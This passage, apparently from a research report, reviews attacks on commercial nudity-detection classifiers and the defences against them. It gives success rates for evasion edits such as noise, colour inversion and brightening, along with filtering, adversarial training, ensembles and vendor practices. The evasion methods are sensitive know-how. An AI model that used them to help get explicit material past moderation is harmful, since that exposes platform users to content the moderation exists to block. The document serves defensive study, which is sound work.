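Li and colleagues ran both filters on their altered pornographic images before sending them to the five commercial services. A site that rents its classifier could also filter images before sending them. Each cell in the table gives the attack success rates in per cent with no filter, the Gaussian filter and the median filter, in that order.

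| Edit | AWS | Azure | Google | Baidu | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 100 / 98 / 8 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 90 | 100 / 61 / 7 |
| Gaussian noise | 46 / 22 / 37 | 56 / 20 / 40 | 54 / 38 / 43 | 2 / 5 / 4 | 3 / 10 / 42 |
| Greyscale | 11 / 11 / 7 | 22 / 10 / 16 | 4 / 4 / 4 | 0 / 4 / 3 | 0 / 22 / 22 |
| Black and white pixels only | 98 / 79 / 98 | 88 / 16 / 88 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 22 / 100 | 88 / 48 / 88 |
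| Brightness | 100 / 98 / 94 | 100 / 34 / 30 | 99 / 97 / 97 | 55 / 63 / 70 | 96 / 98 / 97 |

The median filter cut the success rate of salt-and-pepper noise from 100% to 8% at AWS and 7% at Alibaba, but left it at 100% at Azure and Google. The researchers raised the noise until an image passed, so they could add more to get past a filter. Images that got through the Gaussian filter at Azure, Google and Baidu had almost twice as much noise as before. This is still a drawback for the attacker, because a grainier picture is harder to make out.

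A median filter can also fail when the noise is heavier. Suppose the filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of a nine-pixel block, and noise has turned a quarter of all pixels black or white in equal numbers. The middle value is black or white only if at least five of the nine pixels have the same extreme value, which happens about 0.5% of the time. If the noise affects half the pixels, this happens about 10% of the time, or about 20 times as often.

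No single filter works against every edit, because each edit damages the picture in a different way. The Gaussian filter averages nearby pixels, which blends an image made only of black and white pixels back into greys, and it cut the success rate of this edit at Baidu from 100% to 22%. The median filter made no difference to these images at any service, because the middle value of a group of black and white pixels is also black or white. Neither filter can restore the colour of a greyscale picture or the detail in areas that brightening has turned pure white. Yet both filters cut the success of brightening at Azure to about a third, so the result also depends on the classifier.

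Filtering can also make an attack more successful. Against Alibaba's detector, the median filter raised the success rate of Gaussian noise from 3% to 42%, and either filter raised that of greyscale conversion from 0% to 22%. Converting a picture to greyscale adds no noise, so the filters probably blurred away details that the detector needed. Li and colleagues acknowledge that filtering lowers accuracy somewhat.

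A site could limit this damage by classifying both the original and the filtered version and blocking the upload if the classifier flags either. At Alibaba, about 3% of the images with Gaussian noise would then pass instead of 42%. The site would pay for at least two checks per upload and probably get more false alarms. Li and colleagues did not test this combination.

The researchers put the filters inside their search attacks, so every query went through the defence. The median filter stopped the local search completely because it erased the tiny changes the search uses to measure how the score responds. The boundary method makes much larger changes, so the median filter lowered its success rate by only about 10%. The Gaussian filter had little effect on either search. Both searches could respond to the filtered results, but the researchers did not redesign them around the filters, as an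 informed attacker would.

### Checking each person separately

Yuan and colleagues gave the name Malèna to the detector they built for their crawl of Chinese platforms. Its design exploits two limits on spammers: an advert has to include contact details, and it has to leave enough nudity visible to attract customers. Malèna processes an image in four steps:

1. It identifies the file's real format and splits animations into frames. If the frames look alike, it keeps only the first.
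2. It looks for writing and for the corner squares of a QR code. It repeats the QR search at seven brightness thresholds, so that distorted codes still show up. It discards any image that has neither writing nor a code.
3. A network called Mask R-CNN draws a box around each person and produces a mask, which marks the pixels in the box that belong to the person.
4. Malèna crops each box and sends it to a ResNet-50 classifier, with the mask as a fourth channel beside red, green and blue. If the classifier finds explicit content in any box, Malèna flags the whole image.

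Noise or stickers outside the boxes cannot affect the final classifier, and the mask helps the classifier ignore the background inside the boxes. A spammer therefore has to disguise every exposed person, because one recognisable body is enough to flag the image.

The researchers tested Malèna on 250 altered adverts and 250 other images from the crawl. It flagged 233 images, of which 212 were adverts, so its precision was 91% and its recall 85%. The 21 false alarms were eight pictures of women, six comics, four pictures of athletes and the three photographs of hands and feet mentioned earlier.

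Malèna missed 38 adverts, 26 of them because it failed to detect the writing. An upload filter would have to drop the requirement that images contain writing in order to catch ordinary users' photographs. Dropping it could raise recall but would also remove a safeguard against false alarms. Yuan and colleagues report a precision of only 80% for the explicit-content step, with a recall of 93%.

The test doesn't show how much the crops and masks contributed. To measure that, the researchers would have had to train the same ResNet-50 on whole images and compare the results.

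### When altered adverts are rare

Half the images in the test were altered adverts, compared with about one in a thousand in the crawl. Malèna wrongly flagged 21 of the 250 other images, or 8.4%. If a million uploads included 1,000 adverts, Malèna would catch about 850 of them and wrongly flag about 84,000 other images at that rate, so its precision would fall from 91% to 1%.

At a false-alarm rate of 8.4%, Malèna would have wrongly flagged about 340,000 of the crawl's 4 million images, but the researchers report only 4,353 adverts. This may be because the other images in the test were unusually difficult. The researchers may also have removed false alarms from the crawl by hand, since they describe the adverts as "confirmed". If they did, a site using Malèna would need to do the same.

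If one upload in a thousand were an advert, Malèna could keep its precision of 91% only by wrongly flagging no more than about one in 12,000 of the other images. A test with 250 such images is far too small to measure a rate that low, so the 91% figure is a poor guide to how Malèna would perform on a live site.

Malèna was also slow. On a computer with one graphics card, it processed 26 images a minute, so 4 million would take about 107 days. Over 40% of that time was spent running each image through the four existing detectors, which was necessary for the study but would not be for an upload filter. More or newer graphics cards would also reduce the time.

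Malèna's success on 196 of the 200 gradient-based adversarial images shows only that perturbations computed against *open_nsfw* transferred poorly to a different system. Yuan and colleagues acknowledged that someone who knew Malèna's design could attack the network that finds people. If that network found nobody, Malèna would have nothing to classify and let the image through. They expected such an attack to be difficult but did not try one.

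### Training on altered pictures

A developer can add edited copies of training pictures, such as blurred or greyscale versions, and keep the original labels. This is called augmentation, and it teaches the classifier that the edits don't change the answer. Adversarial training uses perturbations computed against the model itself. In its standard form, the developer looks for the weights θ that minimise

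average over the training images of [largest *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) with no value of δ above ε in size]

An attack such as PGD approximates the largest error for each image, and the developer then adjusts the weights to reduce it. Every update requires a new attack, so an update with ten PGD steps takes roughly eleven times as much computation as usual.

The test of augmentation that most closely resembles moderation is in *Benchmarking Robustness to Adversarial Image Obfuscations*, by Stimberg, Chakrabarti and colleagues at Google (2023). They created 22 strong edits similar to those people had used to get past Google's image-policy classifiers, including overlays, colour patterns, style changes and pictures placed inside other pictures. They applied these edits to ImageNet photographs of everyday objects, and adjusted each edit until a person could still recognise the object in at least 48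 of 50 examples.

In one test, classifiers were trained on 19 types of image edit, with three others kept for testing. Even small models became accurate on the edits they had trained on, and accuracy on unaltered pictures rose slightly. The benefit carried over only partly to the three new edits. On those, a large ResNet trained on all 19 did worse than some bigger models of other designs that had not trained on any of the edits. This suggests that training a nudity filter on edited images is a simple way to handle known edits but offers limited protection against new ones.

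Adversarial training made the classifiers worse at recognising pictures with the three new edits, and augmentation gave no protection against gradient attacks. A site whose main problem is spammers with image editors could therefore be worse off with adversarial training. Stimberg and colleagues fixed the edits in advance, so they did not test an attacker who adapts to the defended model.

Marchiori, Alecci and colleagues (2025), in *DUMB and DUMBer*, studied whether adversarial training is worthwhile when the attacker's substitute model differs from the target. They used three simple tasks, such as telling bicycles from motorbikes, and 240 combinations of image source, architecture, class balance and training method. In nine of the ten training methods, altered pictures made up a fifth of the training set. The researchers measured the benefit as

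mitigation rate = (success rate before training − success rate after) ÷ success rate before

A negative rate means that the training helped the attacker. This happened in 20.53% of comparisons, and in those cases the attack success rate rose by an average of 36% relative to its starting value. But 73% of these cases involved attacks that had originally succeeded no more than about a fifth of the time. A rise from 4% to 5.4%, for example, is a relative increase of about 35%, but it lets few extra images through.

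Attacks failed more often when the attacker knew less about the target. Substitute models that matched the target in image source, architecture and class balance accounted for 1.61% of the failures, and those that matched in none of the three accounted for 28.70%. The design contains six times as many complete mismatches as complete matches, so attacks failed roughly 8% of the time with a complete match and 24% with a complete mismatch. Outsiders who attack a commercial service are usually closer to a complete mismatch.

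The best method overall computed new perturbations throughout training and gradually made them stronger. It often cut the success of strong attacks by more than 60%, but was less effective against weak ones. Training on a mixture of plain edits gave smaller, steadier gains against weak attacks and performed poorly against strong ones. Accuracy on unaltered pictures hardly changed, except that a method using both FGSM and PGD images lowered the average F1 score by 4.26%.

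None of these attackers had the gradients of the hardened model. Even in a complete match, Marchiori and colleagues computed the perturbations on an ordinarily trained counterpart. An attacker might do better with a hardened substitute. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) trained 36 models to study this in *Defense That Attacks* and concluded that hardened substitutes do produce more effective attacks. If that holds for nudity classifiers, a developer who publishes a hardened one could make others easier to attack.

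### Adversarial training tested on pornography

Croce and colleagues tested adversarial training directly on the detection of pornographic images. They hardened CLIP's image encoder without using any nude pictures or labels. For each ImageNet photograph *x*, they trained the new encoder φ to keep the embedding of a perturbed copy close to the embedding that the original encoder φ₀ gave the unaltered photograph. The training minimised

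largest ‖φ(*x* + δ) − φ₀(*x*)‖² with no value of δ above 4/255 in size

They classified each picture by comparing its embedding with those of 500 harmless and 500 pornographic reference images and using the label of the most similar one. They then attacked the classifier with perturbations of up to 8/255, twice the limit used in training. The table compares this classifier with one built the same way on ordinary CLIP, with LAION's detector, and with LAION's detector combined with robust CLIP. The last column gives the results of a separate attack intended to get harmless pictures flagged.

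| Classifier | Pornography caught, unaltered | Pornography caught, attacked | Harmless images flagged, unaltered | Harmless images flagged, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 99.4% | 4.2% | 4.6% | 100% |
| Robust CLIP | 98.4% | 82.8% | 7.8% | 43.6% |
| LAION detector | 99.6% | 28.2% | 1.8% | 86.9% |
| LAION detector and robust CLIP | 99.8% | 91.0% | 10.4% | 90.7% |

Hardening raised the CLIP classifier's detection rate for attacked pornography from 4.2% to 82.8%, but it also raised the false alarm rate on unaltered pictures from 4.6% to 7.8%. The combined system caught 91.0% under attack but flagged more than one in ten harmless pictures. On the site imagined earlier, with 990,000 harmless uploads a day, it would raise about 103,000 false alarms a day, compared with about 18,000 for LAION's detector alone. A site could send flagged pictures to a slower second check instead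 of blocking them.

Croce and colleagues also adversarially trained an encoder to match ImageNet labels instead of CLIP's original embeddings. In a test that added an intermediate class for suggestive pictures, this encoder detected only 79.0% of unaltered pornography, compared with 92.2% for the encoder that preserved the embeddings. Training on ImageNet labels, which cover categories such as dogs and furniture, may have discarded information useful for recognising nudity.

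The attack in these tests had no access to the reference images, but it used the robust encoder's own gradients, which makes the 82.8% more convincing than a result against perturbations made for another model. The figure applies only to small perturbations. Croce and colleagues did not test negatives, heavy grain or stickers, and the results from Stimberg and colleagues suggest that protection against one kind of change may not extend to the other.

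### A fine-tuned vision-language model

Qu and colleagues created PerspectiveVision by fine-tuning LLaVA with low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Each training example had an image, a list of forbidden categories and the correct answer. They sometimes removed an unsafe image's category from the list and changed the answer to "safe", so that the model would learn to apply whichever list it was given.

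PerspectiveVision had an average F1 score of 0.836 on five image collections outside its training data, slightly above GPT-4V's 0.830. On the collection of nude and harmless pictures, PerspectiveVision scored 0.986 and GPT-4V 0.991. A much smaller classifier, which Qu and colleagues built by adapting CLIP to PerspectiveVision's training images, scored 0.984. A site that only needs to detect nudity may gain little accuracy from using PerspectiveVision instead of the smaller classifier.

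The improvement in robustness looks much bigger. Across random noise and three gradient attacks, PerspectiveVision's robust accuracy averaged 0.952 on held-out images from the main collection and 0.912 on AI-generated images from another collection. No attack lowered it below 0.884. Model size can't explain the gain over the original LLaVA, because fine-tuning barely changes the number of parameters. Qu and colleagues did not report attacks on the small CLIP classifier, so their results don't show whether that classifier would have gained as much robustness from the same training images.

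Qu and colleagues gave the attacker full access to PerspectiveVision's gradients, but they used the standard attacks whose weaknesses were described earlier. The high scores are therefore weak evidence that the model would withstand a determined attacker.

Model size may help more against ordinary edits. Stimberg and colleagues found that larger models within each family they tested tended to do better on the three new edits, though none matched people. The 2026 audit by Alecci and colleagues found no clear benefit from using a large general model for commercial moderation.

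### Several classifiers together

A site can run several classifiers and block an upload if any of them flags it. If two classifiers each miss 10% of altered nudes and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss 1%, but if they miss the same pictures, the second catches no additional nudes. The combination also blocks every harmless picture that either classifier flags, as the test of LAION's detector with robust CLIP shows.

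The adverts from the 2018 crawl suggest that detectors often miss the same images. All four detectors missed 35.6% of the adverts, but their separate miss rates would predict about 19% if their mistakes were unrelated. The true overlap was probably greater, because the collection left out adverts that all four had caught. The combination still did much better than any single detector, but a site would have had to run four classifiers on every upload.

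Adding a classifier helps only if it can recognise the content in question. Researchers often pair Q16 with NudeNet, and Qu and colleagues measured an F1 score of 0.665 for the pair across the categories they cover. Q16 does not detect sexual content, so adding it to NudeNet widens the range of harms a filter covers but does not add a second check for nudity.

Neither the crawl nor the test of Q16 with NudeNet involved an attacker who knew which classifiers were combined. Such an attacker could look for one perturbation that lowers every classifier's score. This should be easier when the classifiers share an encoder, as many CLIP-based filters do.

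Alecci and colleagues recommend combining several signals and sending uncertain or high-risk images to further automatic checks or human reviewers. They did not test such a system, and they point out that an uploader can make a simple edit at almost no cost, while the site has to pay for every extra check on every picture it receives, including harmless ones.

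## How vendors and platforms have responded

Li and colleagues reported the weaknesses they found to the cloud companies covered in their 2019 study. They write that they received "very active and positive acknowledgements", but these do not show whether the companies changed their detectors.

A weakness in a classifier is harder to repair than an ordinary security flaw, which a software company can patch and outsiders can retest with the old attack. To fix a classifier, the company has to retrain the model or add another check, and the new version may handle the reported edit but fail on a similar one. Such a repair could explain why Amazon's greyscale failures fell between 2019 and 2026, but there are other possible explanations.

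The 2026 audit of OpenAI, Amazon and Google doesn't mention any report to the three companies or any reply from them. Alecci and colleagues released their experimental materials, which would help the companies repeat the tests. Publishing the list of edits gave attackers little new, since any image editor can produce a negative.

### Advice to customers

Companies that sell moderation services leave many decisions to the customer. OpenAI's guide, for example, suggests using its category scores to fill a human-review queue, and Google's Robinson advised customers to choose the likelihood rating at which they act. AWS's *Metrics for evaluating content moderation in Amazon Rekognition* gives more detailed instructions for testing a classifier. It recommends that a customer collect a random sample of its own uploads, such as a week's worth, and have people label each image according to the site's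 rules. The customer then runs the sample through the service at several thresholds and compares the results with the labels. AWS suggests using 1,000 to 10,000 images, though it says larger samples are better.

In AWS's worked example, a sample of 10,000 images contains 50 unsafe ones. The service catches 45 of them and wrongly flags 150 safe ones, so only 23% of the flagged images are unsafe. Reviewers would have to check 195 images, or just under 2% of the sample. AWS advises customers to match this workload to their number of reviewers, but its formula for the share of images flagged is wrong. The formula adds the false positive rate to the true positive rate, which would give 91.5% in this example.

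The procedure measures accuracy on the pictures that people already upload and has no step for altering them. A random sample would rarely contain enough altered nudes to measure robustness. At the rate Yuan and colleagues found on the two Chinese platforms, one altered advert in about 930 images, a sample of 1,000 to 10,000 would include between one and eleven. A site would instead have to edit nude pictures that the classifier flags and run them again. The 45 pictures caught in AWS's example would be too few for a precise result. If the true attack success rate were 10%, the estimate could easily be off by nine percentage points in either direction.

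For customers who can't label a whole sample, AWS also suggests labeling only the images that the service flagged. AWS acknowledges that this method can't show how many unsafe images the service missed, but says that customers can still use it to measure the true positive rate. That is a mistake, because the true positive rate is the share of unsafe images that the service caught, and calculating it requires the number missed.

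This shortcut could mislead a site whose users start disguising their pictures. Suppose users turned the 45 detected images into photographic negatives, and 44% then passed, as in the 2026 audit of Amazon. The service would catch only 25 of them and still wrongly flag 150 safe images, so the share of flagged images that are unsafe would fall from 23% to 14%. A site that looked only at flagged images might conclude that its filter had become too strict and raise the threshold, which would let even more nudity through.

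Human review can also miss altered images. The product page *Amazon Rekognition Content Moderation* recommends sending low-confidence predictions to people. Customers can use outside reviewers from companies AWS has screened for quality and security, and the reply for each image shows whether it needs review. By default, however, AWS leaves out labels below 50% confidence. If an edit lowers a nude photograph's strongest label to 40%, the reply contains no labels, just as it would for a landscape. A site that builds its review queue from these replies would never send the photograph to a person. To catch such images, the site can request lower-confidence labels or also review a random sample of images that had no labels.

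### Published performance figures

AWS says on its product page that the service can automatically flag "up to 95%" of unsafe content. The page doesn't describe a test behind the figure or give results for altered images. In the 2026 audit, Amazon caught nearly 95% of unaltered pornographic images, but little more than half of the same images with their colors inverted.

The customer stories on the page mostly describe convenience and savings. ZOZO, a Japanese fashion retailer, says the service helped it cut manual review by up to 40% on WEAR, its site for sharing outfits. That figure doesn't measure how much nudity gets through, because a filter that misses more images can also reduce reviewers' workload.

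OpenAI's information sheet also gives no results for altered images, so customers who want to know how either service handles them have to run their own tests or rely on researchers.

AWS lets customers train their own models with a tool called Custom Labels. Its suggested uses include removing offensive messages from online shops and blurring logos in live broadcasts, but a site could also train a model on altered nudes from its own uploads. Judging by tests by Stimberg and colleagues, this training might not help with new edits.

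### Drawings and model updates

AWS announced in February 2024 that its moderation service could label animated and illustrated content (AWS, 2024). Customers can use these labels to include such images in their rules or exclude them. For example, a site could ban nude photographs but allow nude drawings.

Recognising a drawing is a different task from recognising nudity, and labelling images as drawings could create a new weakness. A site that exempts illustrations could let through a repainted nude photograph even if the service detected the nudity correctly. A safer rule would allow illustrated nudity only after a person had checked whether the image came from a photograph.

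An update also doesn't affect pictures that are already online unless the site checks them again. AWS closed its batch image moderation feature to new customers on 30 April 2026, according to AWS's *Amazon Rekognition Image*. Customers who had used it in the previous 12 months kept access, and new customers can still recheck old uploads with the standard service.

### A public model that no longer changes

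Yahoo archived *open_nsfw* on 18 October 2019, about three years after releasing it. Wolfram still distributes a copy of the model, and the port Open-NSFW 2 keeps it working with newer software.

Anyone can download *open_nsfw* and test altered pictures on their own computer, with no query fees, no limit on attempts and no account for a site to suspend. An attacker can also compute the model's gradients. A site that uses the model can keep its threshold secret, but that offers little protection against an image whose score is close to zero.

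If researchers find a new weakness in Yahoo's classifier, nobody can repair every copy at once. Each site would have to retrain or replace its own. Yahoo never released the training pictures, so a site would need to collect new ones to retrain it. Adding a second classifier would be easier.

The lack of updates helps researchers because a result from 2018 still applies to *open_nsfw* today if the software prepares images in the same way. A commercial company, by contrast, may have replaced its model several times since a study tested it.

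### Meta's rules and tests

Platforms can ban attempts to disguise nudity as well as nudity itself. Meta's *Circumventing Systems* advertising rule bans techniques meant to hide an advert's content or the page it leads to. This lets Meta reject a disguised advert without deciding exactly how explicit the underlying picture is. A reviewer or classifier still has to notice the disguise, and the rule doesn't cover ordinary posts.

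In 2021, Meta released AugLy, a library of realistic image edits that developers can use to create altered test pictures or add edited copies to a training set. The release made such tests easier for other companies, but it doesn't show how well Meta's own nudity classifier handles the edits.

Meta has since described more of its enforcement, though mostly for problems related to nudity rather than nudity itself. *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, which Meta published in March 2026, reports early tests of AI systems that look for adult sexual solicitation. These systems caught more than twice as much banned content as people did and made fewer mistakes. The comparison doesn't show how much they missed. If people had caught 20% of the banned content, a system that caught 45% would have more than doubled that but still missed over half. Sexual solicitation can also consist entirely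 of words, so the result is little evidence of how well the systems handle altered images. Meta says that people still write the policies, monitor performance and make the most complex decisions.

Responding in August 2026 to reports of adverts containing child sexual abuse material, Meta said many of them predated new technology for blocking banned adverts at upload, according to Engadget's *Meta apps displayed ads that contained AI-generated CSAM*. Checking at upload matters for nudity too, because a better classifier could have stopped the pornographic adverts that AI Forensics found only if Meta had also applied it to adverts.

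Meta announced further child-safety measures in October, including an AI agent that searches Meta's defences for weaknesses, according to The Pioneer's *Meta deploys AI tools to curb child abuse ads* (2026). This practice, called red-teaming, comes closest to the testing that researchers recommend, because an agent can keep trying new methods as the defences change. But the article doesn't give a success rate or describe what the agent tries, so it offers no evidence about Meta's nudity classifiers. The other measures include better checks on where adverts lead, new searches for material that earlier systems missed, and stronger detection of banned users who open new accounts.

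### Layered moderation

In layered moderation, a site combines its classifier with checks that don't depend on recognising what a picture shows, such as checks on links and returning users. An image then has to get past several different tests.

One common layer of defense compares uploads with pictures the site has already banned. Software reduces each banned picture to a short fingerprint, based on features such as its broad pattern of light and dark, and looks for uploads with a similar one. The fingerprint is meant to stay nearly the same when someone resizes or recompresses the image, whereas an exact file comparison fails if a single pixel changes. This method works only on pictures somebody has already identified, so it can't detect a new nude photograph.

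The adverts Yuan and colleagues collected suggest that fingerprint matching could stop many altered images. More than a quarter were versions of a single picture, although some may have been too heavily altered to match. A site could also compare contact details. It could have stopped 669 of the adverts by blocking a single QR code, without having to recognise nudity, provided its software could read any distorted copies.

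A site can also check account behaviour, looking for new accounts that post many links, groups of accounts that post the same material, or old accounts that suddenly change their behaviour. Spammers are easier to find this way because they need to post often to reach customers. When someone posts one nude photograph from an ordinary account, the site has much less account evidence to use and relies more on the classifier.

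User reports can catch images that every automatic check missed, but only after someone has seen them. Reports also depend on who sees the image. Someone who finds pornography in a cooking discussion will probably report it, but members of a group that exchanges such pictures may not.

Reviewers make the final decision on difficult cases. They add the most protection when they see images from user reports, account signals and random checks as well as those a classifier was uncertain about.

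Each layer of detection costs money. Li and colleagues list what five cloud companies charged per 1,000 images at the time of their study: $0.17 at Baidu, $0.27 at Alibaba, $1 at AWS and Azure, and $1.50 at Google. A site with a million uploads a day would have paid $1,000 a day to check them all with AWS and another $1,500 to add Google. It could reduce the cost by sending only some images to Google, but it would need a way to choose them that doesn't rely entirely on AWS's results.

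Large platforms can spread these costs over many users. Alecci and colleagues point out that OpenAI's free service is particularly attractive to small developers without their own moderation system. It may be the only moderation those developers have. The researchers also recommend that sites regularly test their systems on realistically altered images.

### Secrecy and outside checks

According to Alecci and colleagues, Amazon and Google disclose too little about their moderation models for outsiders to describe the architecture. Keeping a model private makes gradient attacks harder, and the contrast with *open_nsfw* shows that a company would lose this protection by publishing everything.

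Secrecy offers much less protection against ordinary edits, because inverting a photograph's colours requires no knowledge of the model. Secrecy also makes failures harder to explain. Outside researchers can see that Amazon's service often passes colour-inverted photographs, but they can't tell whether the cause is the training pictures, the preparation of the image or the model itself. They also need a new audit to find out whether an update fixed the problem.

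Price also limits these audits. Alecci and colleagues ran their larger tests only on OpenAI's free service, so the public knows more about its weaknesses than about those of its paid competitors. This could make OpenAI's service look worse by comparison.

A company could publish robustness results without releasing its model. For each version, it could report how many flagged images pass after a fixed set of edits, along with the similarity limit and threshold it used. Attackers would learn which edits work best, but they can already find that out by sending a few pictures to the service. Customers could compare services and see whether an update made their filter better or worse at recognising altered nudity.
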